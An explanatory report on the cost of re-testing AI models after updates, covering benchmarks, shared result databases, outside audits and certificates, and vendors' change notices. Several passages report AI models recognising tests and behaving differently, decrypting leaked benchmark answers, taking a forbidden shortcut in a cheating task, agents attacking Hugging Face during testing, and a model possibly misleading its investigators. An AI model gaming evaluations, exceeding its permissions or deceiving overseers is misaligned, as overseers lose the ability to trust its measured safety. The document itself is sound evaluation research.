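Two testers can run the same test cases and get different scores. One early Llama model scored 63.7 on a well-known exam-style benchmark in one report and 48.8 in another because the testers used different software. An international network of government AI safety institutes also found that differences in how they parsed answers affected their results, and *I used safety benchmarks to test agentic scaffolding* criticizes the muted reaction to that finding.

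The UK's AI Security Institute offers a free evaluation tool called Inspect, which anyone can use. An Inspect task combines a dataset of test cases with a scorer that marks the answers. The retailer could enter its 1,000 conversations and scoring rules once, then rerun them on each new model. This would save programming time, but the retailer would still have to write the cases and pay for every answer.

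Inspect's use is hard to measure because people can download it without registering. The developers of Drupal, free software for building websites, have designed a shared collection of AI tests to fit Inspect's format. Arcadia Impact, a non-profit, has used Inspect to run GAIA, the web-research benchmark described earlier.

The British government funds the AI Security Institute and so pays for much of Inspect's development. Deployers have less access to the institute's findings than to Inspect. By the time it published *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models, but it had shared the results mainly within government and with AI companies.

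### Shared results: Every Eval Ever

If someone has already tested the right version, a deployer may be able to use the recorded result rather than run the evaluation. Every Eval Ever is a shared format and public database for such results. It comes from the EvalEval Coalition, a research group hosted by Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and the research organisation EleutherAI.

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a database of test results. Each record has fields for who ran the test, which model they tested, how they accessed it, what settings they used and how to read the score. It can also include every prompt and answer. Free software converts logs from Inspect and two other common testing programs into this format. Nobody can overwrite a record once the database accepts it, so when two testers get different results, both stay visible.

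IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* counts about 230,000 results for more than 22,000 models. It estimates that reproducing them would cost up to $370,000, or about $1.60 per result. The estimate excludes agent runs, reasoning models and repeated runs, for which reusing results would save far more.

Hugging Face argues that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the methods for shortening tests combined. This claim seems too strong for agent benchmarks. Using a result twice halves its cost per use, and the shorter agent tests described earlier save about that much or more. The argument is stronger for benchmarks that train a new model as part of the test, because no general method exists for shortening those.

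Individual answers also help testers find out why two results differ. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks and compared each answer's score with the official records. Most scores matched, but the comparison revealed two problems that an average score would have hidden. One official record contained empty answers from a model, all marked zero. On another benchmark, the two runs had used different questions despite following the same instructions.

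Missing details limit how far the retailer can rely on the database. About 98% of the results do not state which company or service ran the model. Because of silent updates, the retailer also could not be sure that a result from March still describes the model it uses in June. To find negative flips, it would need the individual answers, which contributors do not have to supply.

### Rerunning safety experiments on new models

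Some safety research never becomes part of a standard suite, and nobody repeats it when a new model comes out. Second Look Research, a group that replicates AI safety studies, wants to rerun a selection of these experiments whenever a developer releases a frontier model. A trusted undergraduate would run them overnight and check the results, and a more experienced colleague would read the write-up before publication. The group would also report when nothing had changed, and keep a public record of trends.

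The group expects most papers to cost between $0 and $5,000 to rerun. At $5,000 each, rerunning ten papers on six new models a year would cost $300,000, and every deployer could read the results. The group has already found that the results of a set of Google experiments on monitoring models' written reasoning still hold for GPT-5.5, a much more capable model than those in the original study.

The group expects several difficulties. Published code may be incomplete or use different settings from those in the paper, so the group plans to start with studies it has already replicated. Explaining a result clearly can take longer than producing it. Some experiments involve training the model, which outsiders usually cannot do with the most advanced systems.

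The group planned a pilot for autumn 2026 with one part-time undergraduate and a small computing budget. There are no known results from it yet.

### Why too few people pay for shared suites

A shared evaluation is a *public good* because once someone has published it, everyone can use it, including those who paid nothing. In the example with 200 deployers, the common evaluation costs $100,000 and saves each deployer $7,500 in its own testing. No single deployer would pay $100,000 to save $7,500, even though together they would save $1.5 million.

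The deployers could split the cost, but each would save $500 by letting the others pay. Even if half refused, the other 100 would pay $1,000 each and still benefit. Sharing the cost is worthwhile as long as at least 14 deployers are willing to pay, so a small group of large deployers could fund the evaluation for everyone. Someone would still have to organise the group and persuade its members not to wait for others to pay.

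The organiser could instead charge for access to the results. That would stop deployers from using them for free, but it would also exclude some small deployers and prevent outsiders from checking the work.

In practice, the money comes from organisations with their own reasons to pay. The working group behind AILuminate includes experts from Google, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA, according to KMWorld's *MLCommons introduces AILuminate an important benchmark to measure the safety of LLMs*. Some of these companies develop models that the benchmark may grade. MLCommons asks for more funding in *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*. Charities support other projects. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences among the funders of CRUX, a Princeton project that tests AI agents on open-ended, real-world tasks.

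Upkeep is harder to fund than a new benchmark because it brings researchers little credit. Second Look Research notes that rerunning an old experiment is unlikely to lead to a full publication, so experienced researchers prefer other work. Every Eval Ever tries to give more credit by making significant contributors co-authors. *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, a plan for a replication team, considers paying outsiders a bounty for each replication. It rejects the idea for ambitious studies, since computing alone could cost an outsider thousands of dollars before any bounty was paid.

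One commenter on that plan doubted that replication needs special support, because important results attract scrutiny anyway and AI companies probably test useful methods themselves. The plan's author replied that companies don't publish any such checks they run, and that other researchers could build on a mistaken result before it becomes famous enough to be checked. Deployers can't use the results of unpublished checks either.

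### Leaked tests

Publishing a test can make it less useful. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes how answers to BrowseComp, a public test of web research, had spread through academic papers, blog posts and code-sharing sites, where a model could come across them while searching. In some cases, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the test and decrypted its answers.

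Leaked tests are a particular problem for re-evaluation because a new version's training data is usually more recent than the old version's, and so more likely to include the test. The new version's score may rise because it has learned the expected answers, which can hide a real regression.

AILuminate keeps half its prompts private. MLCommons says that developers get no advance access to the official prompts or the grader. Comparing a model's results on the two halves can also help show whether it trained on the public prompts. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 120 of the 12,000 private prompts but only 60 of the 12,000 public ones. If MLCommons divided the prompts at random, chance would almost never produce such a gap, so the model has probably trained on the public set.

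Private prompts don't stay completely private, however, because testing a hosted model means sending them to the vendor's servers. The vendor can promise not to store them, and the tester can replace some of them regularly. Replacing a quarter of the 12,000 private prompts each year would take 1,000 hours at 20 minutes per prompt and cost $100,000 for one language.

In *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, Cam (2026) proposes that developers remove details of evaluations from training data. This could protect public tests too, but the case for it is still mostly conceptual, and a deployer would depend on the vendor to do it.

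### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, even if it has never seen the answers. When Anthropic examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos 5.2 during safety audits, it found evidence in 43% of transcripts that linked the model's recognition of a test to a choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company did not report whether this made the model look safer or less safe. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models' recognition of tests rose from almost nothing to near American levels within months.

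Safety tests can make a model look more or less safe than it is in use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations during real use. The tests involved long tasks in which an agent met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models looked less safe in the tests than they were in use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was meant to measure substantially improved its results if the description was right and substantially worsened them if it was wrong.

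peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a large effect in the other direction. In a task that tempted the model to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% after peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference, with rates of 57% and 53%. The result is tentative, as it comes from a few days' work on one task. It may also fit Hsu and Arnesen's findings, because the added line hinted at what the test measured.

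The retailer could be misled if the new version recognises more tests than the old one. Suppose both versions would leak an address in 2% of real conversations. If the new one recognises half the tests and never leaks in those, its measured rate is 1%. The retailer would see an improvement even though the leak rate for its customers hadn't changed.

A model can probably recognise a famous public suite more easily than a customer's ordinary question. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* therefore describes a method that takes recent real conversations, stripped of identifying details, and has the new model continue them. OpenAI notes that outside evaluators generally can't do this, because AI companies cannot share their users' private conversations. The retailer can replay its own conversations if its privacy rules allow it, which makes replay a good use of the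 money set aside for local validation.

### Users that a common suite misses

No shared suite can represent every deployer's customers. Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover only 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). Translating the benchmarks would not be enough on its own. MLCommons' *The Performance and Representation Gap* (2026) says that models answer questions about the Global North more reliably and appropriately than questions about the Global South. MLCommons planned to release a first benchmark for culturally specific risks in summer 2026.

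A common suite also doesn't cover the retailer's returns policy or its order look-up tool. AILuminate can show that a model handles a message about suicide badly, but not whether the retailer's assistant passes the customer to staff. The retailer needs its own tests for that, so the calculation above includes local validation.

Deployers with similar customers can share more of the work. A group of online shops could write common tests for refunds, privacy and late deliveries, with each shop filling in its own prices and deadlines. If the group spent $20,000 on the common tests and each member saved $2,000, it would need more than ten members to save money overall.

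Relying on one suite also means that every deployer misses the same faults. If 200 deployers each had their own suite, and each suite independently had a 2% chance of including a test for an unusual fault, there would be a 98% chance that at least one suite tested for it. The other deployers would benefit only if whoever found the fault told them. A shared suite could keep much of this advantage if deployers contributed the failures they found locally as new test cases, with customers' details removed.

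## Third-party assurance when the system keeps changing

*Third-party assurance* is testing or auditing by an organisation that neither built nor uses the system. A vendor that runs a shared test suite on its own model can publish only the results it likes. An outside evaluator can choose its own tests, examine evidence that the vendor keeps confidential, and sign a conclusion that customers, insurers and courts can use. But that conclusion describes the system as it was during the assessment. If the system changes a month later, someone has to check whether the conclusion still holds, and someone has to pay for that check.

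### What an outside evaluator adds

The people who test the retailer's assistant may also have written its prompt, and they have reasons to want a release to pass. An outsider has fewer such reasons and may have skills the retailer lacks. OpenAI describes using outsiders to test its models for dangerous abilities, review its test methods, and try the models on tasks from the outsiders' specialist fields. At the retailer, someone reviewing the test methods might discover that the automated grader misses half the leaked addresses, and a fraud investigator might talk the assistant into revealing an address.

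Outside evaluators' conclusions are still limited by the tests that exist. AISI considers the science too young for an independent evaluation to certify that a system is safe. Huo (2026) reported for NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, while many questions remain about the science and the evaluators' independence. A deployer can therefore rely more on a narrow finding, such as how often an assistant reveals an address under stated conditions, than on a general verdict of "safe".

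### An engagement from scope to expiry

AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, covers assistants like the retailer's. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched it in 2025.

According to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, AIUC-1 does not define an AI agent, so the company seeking the certificate decides which product, tools and data the assessment will cover. A retailer that buys a certified assistant should check that the certificate covers the model version and tools it will use. The assessment will not have covered the retailer's own prompt and documents.

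The evaluator then needs access. For a customer-service agent, a working copy and the company's policies may be enough. Judging a frontier developer takes much more. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, based partly on how much the auditor can see. At the lowest, which the paper calls the peak of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the methods for the top two levels do not yet exist.

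In *What is AIUC-1?*, Sigman (2026) explains that AIUC next looks for gaps in the company's safeguards and helps to close them. It then tests the agent for problems such as invented answers, leaked data and unsafe use of tools, and an auditor reviews the evidence. Sigman, who works for Schellman, the first auditor that AIUC approved, estimates that the whole process takes four to eight weeks. Fin, which sells customer-service agents, says in *AIUC-1 Certification* that it can take up to ten. One weakness is that AIUC helps the company prepare for a test that AIUC runs.

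A large number of tests can still provide limited evidence about any one risk. Harvey, which sells AI to lawyers, reports passing more than 3,000 AIUC-1 tests with no critical failures. If only 500 of them concerned privacy, the rule of three would support a claim, with about 95% confidence, that critical privacy failures occur in fewer than 6 in 1,000 uses, provided the tests resembled real use.

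A third-party report should tell readers what the evaluator saw and who controlled the wording. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), an assessment of part of an Anthropic risk report, discloses that METR read a draft of an internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR also tries to mark each conclusion that depends on non-public evidence, so that readers can see how much they are taking on trust.

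An AIUC-1 certificate expires after 12 months, and the company must repeat the technical tests at least every three months to keep it.

### When the system changes next month

The retailer makes 39 changes a year to its model, prompts and documents. If a certificate covered only one exact version, it would last about nine days on average. The retailer would make three to seven changes during an engagement of four to ten weeks, so the certificate would be out of date by the time it was issued.

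Brundage and colleagues recommend that every finding come with explicit assumptions and lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. Suppose an evaluator finds that the retailer's assistant reveals addresses in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. The evaluator could agree in advance that new prices in the document store do not affect this finding. After a prompt edit, the finding could stand if the assistant passes the short check of 220 tests described earlier. If the assistant gains a tool for changing delivery addresses, the finding would lapse until the evaluator had tested the tool.

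Evaluators can also return on a schedule, monitor the system continuously, or audit how the company handles changes. The table compares these options for a regression that makes the assistant leak addresses in about 100 of its 100,000 monthly conversations. It assumes that the retailer's own tests miss the leak and that any outside test catches it.

| Outside check | Average time until the evaluator finds the leak | Addresses leaked by then |
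|---|---|---|
| Certificate renewed once a year | 6 months | 600 |
| Retest every three months | 6 weeks | 150 |
| Automated test every day | Half a day | About 2 |
| Yearly audit of the change process | The audit may never find it | Unknown |

Daily monitoring finds the leak soonest, and its computing costs $25,000 a year, as calculated earlier. But the evaluator needs permanent access, and someone has to investigate every alarm. Repeating the same questions would also make it easier for a vendor to tune its model to pass the test.

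In an audit of the change process, the auditor checks whether the company tests its changes and follows its own release gates. Suppose the retailer skipped the required tests for 4 of its 39 changes. An auditor who examined the records of ten randomly chosen changes would have a 71% chance of picking at least one of the four. At two hours per change and $200 an hour, the audit would cost $4,000. It would still be useful after a model swap because it concerns the retailer's procedure rather than one version of the assistant.

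However, a company can faithfully follow a poor procedure. An auditor of the GPT-4o update could have confirmed that OpenAI had run the tests in its release process, but none of those tests measured flattery. Brundage and colleagues therefore want to combine periodic reviews of matters that change slowly, such as governance, with extra reviews after major releases or incidents and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest.

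### Retest intervals and prices

Existing schemes rely mostly on the calendar.

| Scheme | What it covers | Repeat checks |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | One AI agent product | Tests at least every three months, audit every year |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How a company manages its AI | Surveillance audit every year |
| UL certification for AI products | One product | Visit every year during a three-year certificate |
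| Cloud Security Alliance guidelines | Companies that supply models or applications | Independent audit at least every year |

AIUC also revises its standard every quarter. New tests can catch new kinds of attack, but they make it harder to tell whether a changed score comes from the agent or from the tests. AIUC would need to keep some tests the same to measure regressions. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

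ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for a company's policies and procedures. UL Solutions' *AI Management System Certification Service Terms* (2026) state that certification to this standard does not guarantee the safety or performance of any specific AI system. AI CERTs reports that UL's product certificate can be suspended without notice if the product changes. That rule keeps outdated certificates from circulating, but it also gives companies a reason to postpone updates.

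The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, comes closest to auditing the change process. Its *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* tell auditors to check that a company's audit policies cover automatic model updates and retraining. Its *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* also call for independent audits after significant changes.

Few prices are public, and there is no known public price for AIUC-1. An unofficial website on the state of AI puts the first-year cost of ISO/IEC 42001 at $85,000 to $150,000 for a company with 50 to 200 employees, and each later surveillance audit at $8,000 to $15,000. These are rough figures from a weak source. Even $85,000 is about the retailer's whole annual budget for re-evaluation, and the standard would not replace any of the retailer's tests.

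### Health-care assurance laboratories

Hospitals have considered sharing outside evaluators since before the current agent schemes existed. In late 2024, Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works* described a plan by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of more than 3,000 health systems, technology companies and patient advocates. The coalition wanted a network of "assurance labs" that would validate medical AI and keep checking its performance. A lab could not have commercial ties to the vendor whose model it was validating.

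The coalition planned to test tools on data representing a particular region's patients, since a model trained on patients in Boston may fail in Santa Fe. Robert Califf, then head of the FDA, said he knew of no US health system capable of the validation needed. Sanford Health, with 48 medical centres, had its own committee and data team to check new tools but still relied on outside studies. Its chief medical officer for virtual care thought smaller systems could hardly sustain such work.

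A laboratory could pool records from hospitals that each treat too few patients to notice when an update makes a model worse. With 20 sepsis patients from each of 50 hospitals, it would have 1,000 patients and could easily detect a ten-point drop in the detection rate across all the hospitals. It could still miss a drop at a single hospital that, for example, records temperatures differently, so hospitals would also need to validate the model locally. The laboratory would need new records as patients and treatments changed. No prices or fixed retest intervals for these laboratories are known, so their effect on hospitals' costs is uncertain.

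### Too little time and access

A retest requirement has little value if no qualified evaluator has time to carry it out. In July 2026, Axios reported that some testers of frontier models were getting days instead of weeks to test models before a release. Several testers often shared one connection to the model, with capped usage.

Suppose five evaluators share a connection that allows 100 agent runs an hour. Each can complete 480 runs a day, or about 10,000 in three weeks. If no failures appear in those runs, an evaluator can claim that failures occur in fewer than 1 in 3,300 cases. In five days, an evaluator could complete only 2,400 runs, which with no failures would support a claim of fewer than 1 in 800.

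Some test material is also scarce. Chris Canal, head of the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder cybersecurity benchmark built on serious, unpublished software vulnerabilities. One such vulnerability can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and governments bid against the testers. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million, and each would lose its value for testing once public.

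Evaluators need developers' permission to test frontier models. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that evaluators "have to stay on their good side" and attributed the short testing periods and limited access to this dependence. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, lets its members decide when outside assessment is appropriate.

Access has improved since July, at least for a few organisations. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. But Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that their access falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

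Evaluators inside a company can follow changes as they happen. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) agrees with METR that testing just before release comes too late for some risks, and adds that many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it is trying to become an embedded evaluator. Periodic assessments leave long gaps. METR assessed AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes only a tentative plan for a similar exercise late in the year.

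### Verification in California

California has begun to build a wider supply of evaluators. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (November 2026) examines how the state should implement SB 53, its disclosure law for frontier developers. Carnegie supports letting companies design their own safety practices if they disclose the evidence and public bodies can check it. It recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluating AI and ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Evaluators could use incident reports to decide which findings to reopen between scheduled tests.

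A second law, SB 813, supplies part of this system. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". The agency must consider the organizations' technical skill, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess, and set up procedures for suspending those that fall short. CIO Dive, a trade publication, reports that the governor signed a companion law creating a state register of AI auditors.

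SB 813 does not require anyone to hire an evaluator, and it sets no retest interval. A designated organisation has to report each year on its own methods and funding, but a company could keep showing customers an old assessment of a system that has since changed.

The law gives companies a modest reason to commission audits. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court can consider an audit that followed a recognised standard, but the audit does not settle the case. An earlier draft of the law, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have required courts to presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Such protection would encourage companies to get certified but could weaken their reason to test afterwards. In the earlier example, the test was worth $4,800 to the retailer, which bore 30% of the loss from an address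 leak. If a certificate cut that share to 10%, the test would be worth $1,600 to it.

### Who should pay

When the vendor pays for the evaluation, one payment can serve all its customers, so this is usually the cheapest arrangement. It also gives the evaluator a reason to please the company it assesses. Credit-rating agencies had the same incentive before the 2008 financial crisis because companies paid for their own ratings, and Zeltser notes that this contributed to inflated ratings. Besides Schellman, AIUC-1 clients can use the standards company BSI as their auditor, according to *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. Because clients can choose, an auditor known for being strict could lose business.

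SB 813 lets the assessed company pay market rates but forbids any payment that depends on the result. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, makes the same demand. It adds that evaluators should keep full editorial control and have no other major business with the company. These rules prevent a bonus for a good report, but an evaluator may still soften its findings to keep next year's contract. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contract terms, so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor. A company that pays for its own assessment will also tend to buy no more retests than its customers or the scheme require.

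Evaluators can also depend on developers to cover the cost of computing. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during safety testing in July 2026, METR investigated with about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, an amount few evaluators could have paid themselves. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that the work took six days instead of the planned two. METR used an OpenAI model to read more than 70,000 messages from about 1,200 agents, at some $330 per agent. A version of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

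If the deployer, here the retailer, hires the evaluator, the evaluator does not need the vendor's approval for its next contract. But it will usually have less access to the model than an evaluator hired by the vendor, and 200 deployers might each pay for much the same work. The retailer also bears only part of the harm from a leak, so it would buy fewer retests than its customers would want.

An insurer that pays for leaks has a reason to demand good tests, and it can compare failures across many clients. AIUC's founders make this argument for their own business, which sells insurance to the companies it certifies. AIUC's incentive to test well would weaken if a partner insurer paid most of the claims and AIUC mainly earned commission.

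An insurer also counts only the losses it has to cover. If it covered only the retailer's 30% share of losses in the earlier example of unannounced changes, it would choose to check every 67 days, as the retailer would, rather than every 37 days, which is best for everyone together. It would want more frequent checks only if courts made the retailer compensate customers for more of their losses.

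A government body can decide how often to retest a system based on the harm to everyone, and it doesn't depend on fees from vendors. But it has a limited budget and may face political pressure. In June 2026 the EU set up a panel of 60 independent experts who can alert the European Commission to dangerous general-purpose models. TNW points out that this does not settle who pays for the computing. No government is likely to retest every shop's assistant after a prompt edit, so public money would do the most good if spent on widely used models and severe risks.

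Charities now fund many evaluators, and this has drawn criticism too. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some evaluators have been attacked for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement whose donors fund much work on extreme risks from AI. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that members of the AI Evaluator Forum share funders, board members and former employers, including AI companies. Moves to AI companies and funders are common: since finishing their work on Carnegie's report, one contributor has joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and two others have joined Coefficient Giving.

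Shared backgrounds do not show that anyone has distorted a finding, and few people outside this circle have the necessary skills. Brundage and colleagues propose disclosing financial ties and requiring a waiting period for people who move between companies and auditors. Donors can also influence which risks get tested. An evaluator funded to study catastrophes has little reason to check whether a retailer's assistant leaks addresses.

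### When outside assurance lowers the total cost

Outside assurance saves money when it replaces checks that many deployers would otherwise repeat. Suppose a vendor sells a customer-service agent to 100 shops, and each spends $5,000 a year checking it. A certificate with quarterly retests costs the vendor $100,000 a year. If each shop can then cut its own checks by $3,000, the total cost falls by $200,000. With cuts of that size, the certificate saves money if at least 34 shops use the agent. But if the 100 shops trust the certificate so little that each cuts only $500, the total cost rises by $50,000.

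Costs can also rise when different customers ask for different but overlapping certificates. SB 813 directs the state agency to accept existing audits that meet substantially similar requirements, which would let an evaluator reuse evidence instead of collecting it again.

For the retailer alone, a $100,000 certificate would more than double the cost of re-evaluation, and it would still have to test its own edits. The $4,000 audit of its change process would also add to the cost, but it could be worthwhile if it led the retailer to test three model swaps it would otherwise have released untested. At the $10,000 per test used earlier, the tests and the audit would cost $34,000 and prevent $48,000 of expected harm. Only $14,400 of that harm would have fallen on the retailer, so it would probably buy the audit only if a customer, an insurer or the law required one.

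## What vendors tell deployers about changes

When a new model comes out, deployers and outside evaluators test it partly because they don't know what has changed. The vendor knows more, and could describe in a *change report* what changed between two versions and how the model's behaviour differs. Its customers could then focus their tests on the behaviours that changed.

### How much a change report can save

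Suppose the retailer divides its tests for a model swap into ten areas, such as refunds, delivery questions and tone, and testing each area costs about $1,000. In each area, a new model has a 5% chance of causing a serious regression, which would cost the retailer and its customers $50,000 together. The tests catch 80% of these regressions, so testing one area prevents expected harm of

0.05 × 0.8 × $50,000 = $2,000

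Now suppose the vendor reports changes in two areas and no change in the other eight. Let p be the chance of a regression before the report, and r the share of regressions that the vendor finds and discloses. If the vendor never reports a regression that isn't there, the chance that an area reported as unchanged has still become worse is

p(1 − r) / (1 − pr)

The numerator is the chance of a regression that the vendor missed or chose not to report. The denominator is the chance that the vendor reports no change.

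| Share of regressions the vendor discloses (r) | Chance of a regression in an "unchanged" area | Harm that a $1,000 test prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | $2,000 |
| 20% | 4.0% | $1,620 |
| 50% | 2.6% | $1,030 |
| 80% | 1.0% | $420 |
| 95% | 0.3% | $105 |

If the vendor discloses 80% of regressions, the retailer can skip testing the eight unchanged areas. This saves $8,000 per swap and adds $3,300 of expected harm, for a net gain of $4,700. If the vendor discloses only 20%, the expected harm from skipping those tests rises to $12,900, which exceeds the saving. With these figures, the vendor has to disclose just over half of all regressions before skipping the tests makes sense.

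The vendor's report saves the retailer little on testing for the most serious risks. If a privacy regression would cost $1 million, a privacy test still prevents $8,300 of expected harm when r is 80%, so the retailer should run it whatever the vendor reports.

The retailer can estimate r by comparing the vendor's past reports with the regressions it found itself. If it found ten and the vendor had disclosed six of them, its best estimate is 60%, but with so few cases the true share could be between 26% and 88%.

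### Pinned versions and notice of withdrawal

Vendors provide some of what a deployer needs. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it withdraws a generally available model and three months for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance concerns require it to act faster. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days' notice. Google tells customers that its stable models "usually don't change" and promises at least two weeks' notice for preview models. All three also publish some safety results for minor releases, in documents called system cards or model cards.

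| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned versions | Dated names, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07 | A name for each version, without a date since Opus 4.6 | "Stable" names |
| Minimum notice | Six months, three months or, for previews, as little as two weeks | 60 days | Two weeks for previews |
| Advance planning | A shutdown date that software can read | An earliest retirement date, about a year after release | Retirement dates on Google Cloud |
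| After withdrawal | Requests fail, though some customers can pay for continued access | Requests fail | Requests fail or go to a newer model |
| Notes for developers | Changelog and migration guides | Migration guides and a list of withdrawn settings | Release notes and migration guides |
| Safety results for minor releases | An addendum to an earlier system card, as for GPT-5.1 | Some results beside those of earlier models, as for Mythos 5.2 | A model card with differences from the previous version |

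Vendors sometimes give less notice than the minimum they promise. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January, three months later. Both appear to be generally available models, and OpenAI gives no reason in its list for the short notice. In its release notes, Google announced the shutdown of Gemini 3 Pro Preview only 11 days in advance. Anthropic has kept to its minimum but now seldom exceeds it, giving 60 to 62 days' notice for every retirement it announced in 2026.

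The earliest retirement dates are more useful for planning. Anthropic will not retire Sonnet 5.5 before 28 September 2027, so the retailer could test a replacement that summer without waiting for a notice. But some cloud platforms, such as Amazon Bedrock, set their own retirement dates.

A deployer may also lose the tools it used to adapt or test the old model. From January 2027, OpenAI's existing customers will no longer be able to start new fine-tuning jobs through its self-serve platform, and OpenAI will shut down their fine-tuned models when it shuts down the underlying model. OpenAI also plans to close its evaluation product on 30 November 2026 and has advised customers to move to another program, Promptfoo. A retailer that keeps its test cases in its own format avoids part of the work of moving.

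### What a deployer could learn about Gemini 3.7 Flash

Google made Gemini 3.7 Flash generally available on 13 August 2026, with an introductory price set to last until 31 December. On 8 October it deprecated the model and began automatically redirecting requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The release notes contain no earlier warning, though Google may have emailed its customers. A retailer that had pinned 3.7 Flash and missed the announcement would have been serving customers with a model it had never tested. At Anthropic, requests to a retired model fail, so the retailer's assistant would stop working, but the retailer would notice the change.

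The documents for 3.7 Flash say little about individual behaviours. The release notes describe improvements in software engineering, web development and agentic tasks. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, reports some automated safety test results as differences from Gemini 3.6 Flash and concludes that the two models perform similarly. It refers readers to the *Gemini 3.6 Flash* card for the evaluation approach and safety policies, and that card refers them to the one for 3.5 Flash.

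| What the retailer wants to know | What it could learn | What it could not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model as safe as before? | Average results changed little in some automated tests | Which requests now receive worse answers |
| Does it refuse harmless questions? | Unjustified refusals stayed low | Whether the retailer's customers ask the questions it refuses |
| Is it better at its work? | Google reports gains in programming and agents' tasks | Whether it applies a returns policy correctly |
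| Will the retailer's software still work? | Google was phasing out settings such as temperature | Whether the model still issues refunds in the same cases |

A change in the rate of harmful answers is hard to interpret without the starting rate. A rise of one percentage point could mean the rate doubled from 1% to 2% or barely moved from 20% to 21%. The rate can also stay the same while new failures replace old ones.

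Google's technical guidance is more precise. For example, Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* tells developers to remove any text they supply as the start of the model's answer. Programmers can find every place that does this by searching their code, but they can't find changes in the model's behaviour that way, so Google Cloud advises deployers to test output quality whenever the underlying model changes. For those without time for a full migration, it suggests switching to the recommended model and testing all "mission critical features".

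Even a model card with little detail is better than none. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, despite its earlier public commitments. By late 2026, Google DeepMind's *Model cards* listed separate cards for minor releases.

### Anthropic's three serving faults

A vendor can report only the changes it knows about. In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving systems made some of Claude's answers worse while the models' names stayed the same. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes them.

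| Fault | What went wrong | Models affected | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 4 September, when Anthropic corrected the routing |
| Corrupted output | A wrong setting produced Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or errors in code | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 28 August for Opus, 2 September for Sonnet |
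| Faulty word selection | The software sometimes discarded the likeliest next word | Haiku 3.5, and probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 requests | From 25–26 August; reversed on 4 September for Haiku and 12 September for Opus |

The misrouting affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers sent more requests to the wrong ones, and the share peaked at 16% two days later. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. On Amazon Bedrock the misrouting never exceeded 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, so it could have affected two deployers of the same model very differently.

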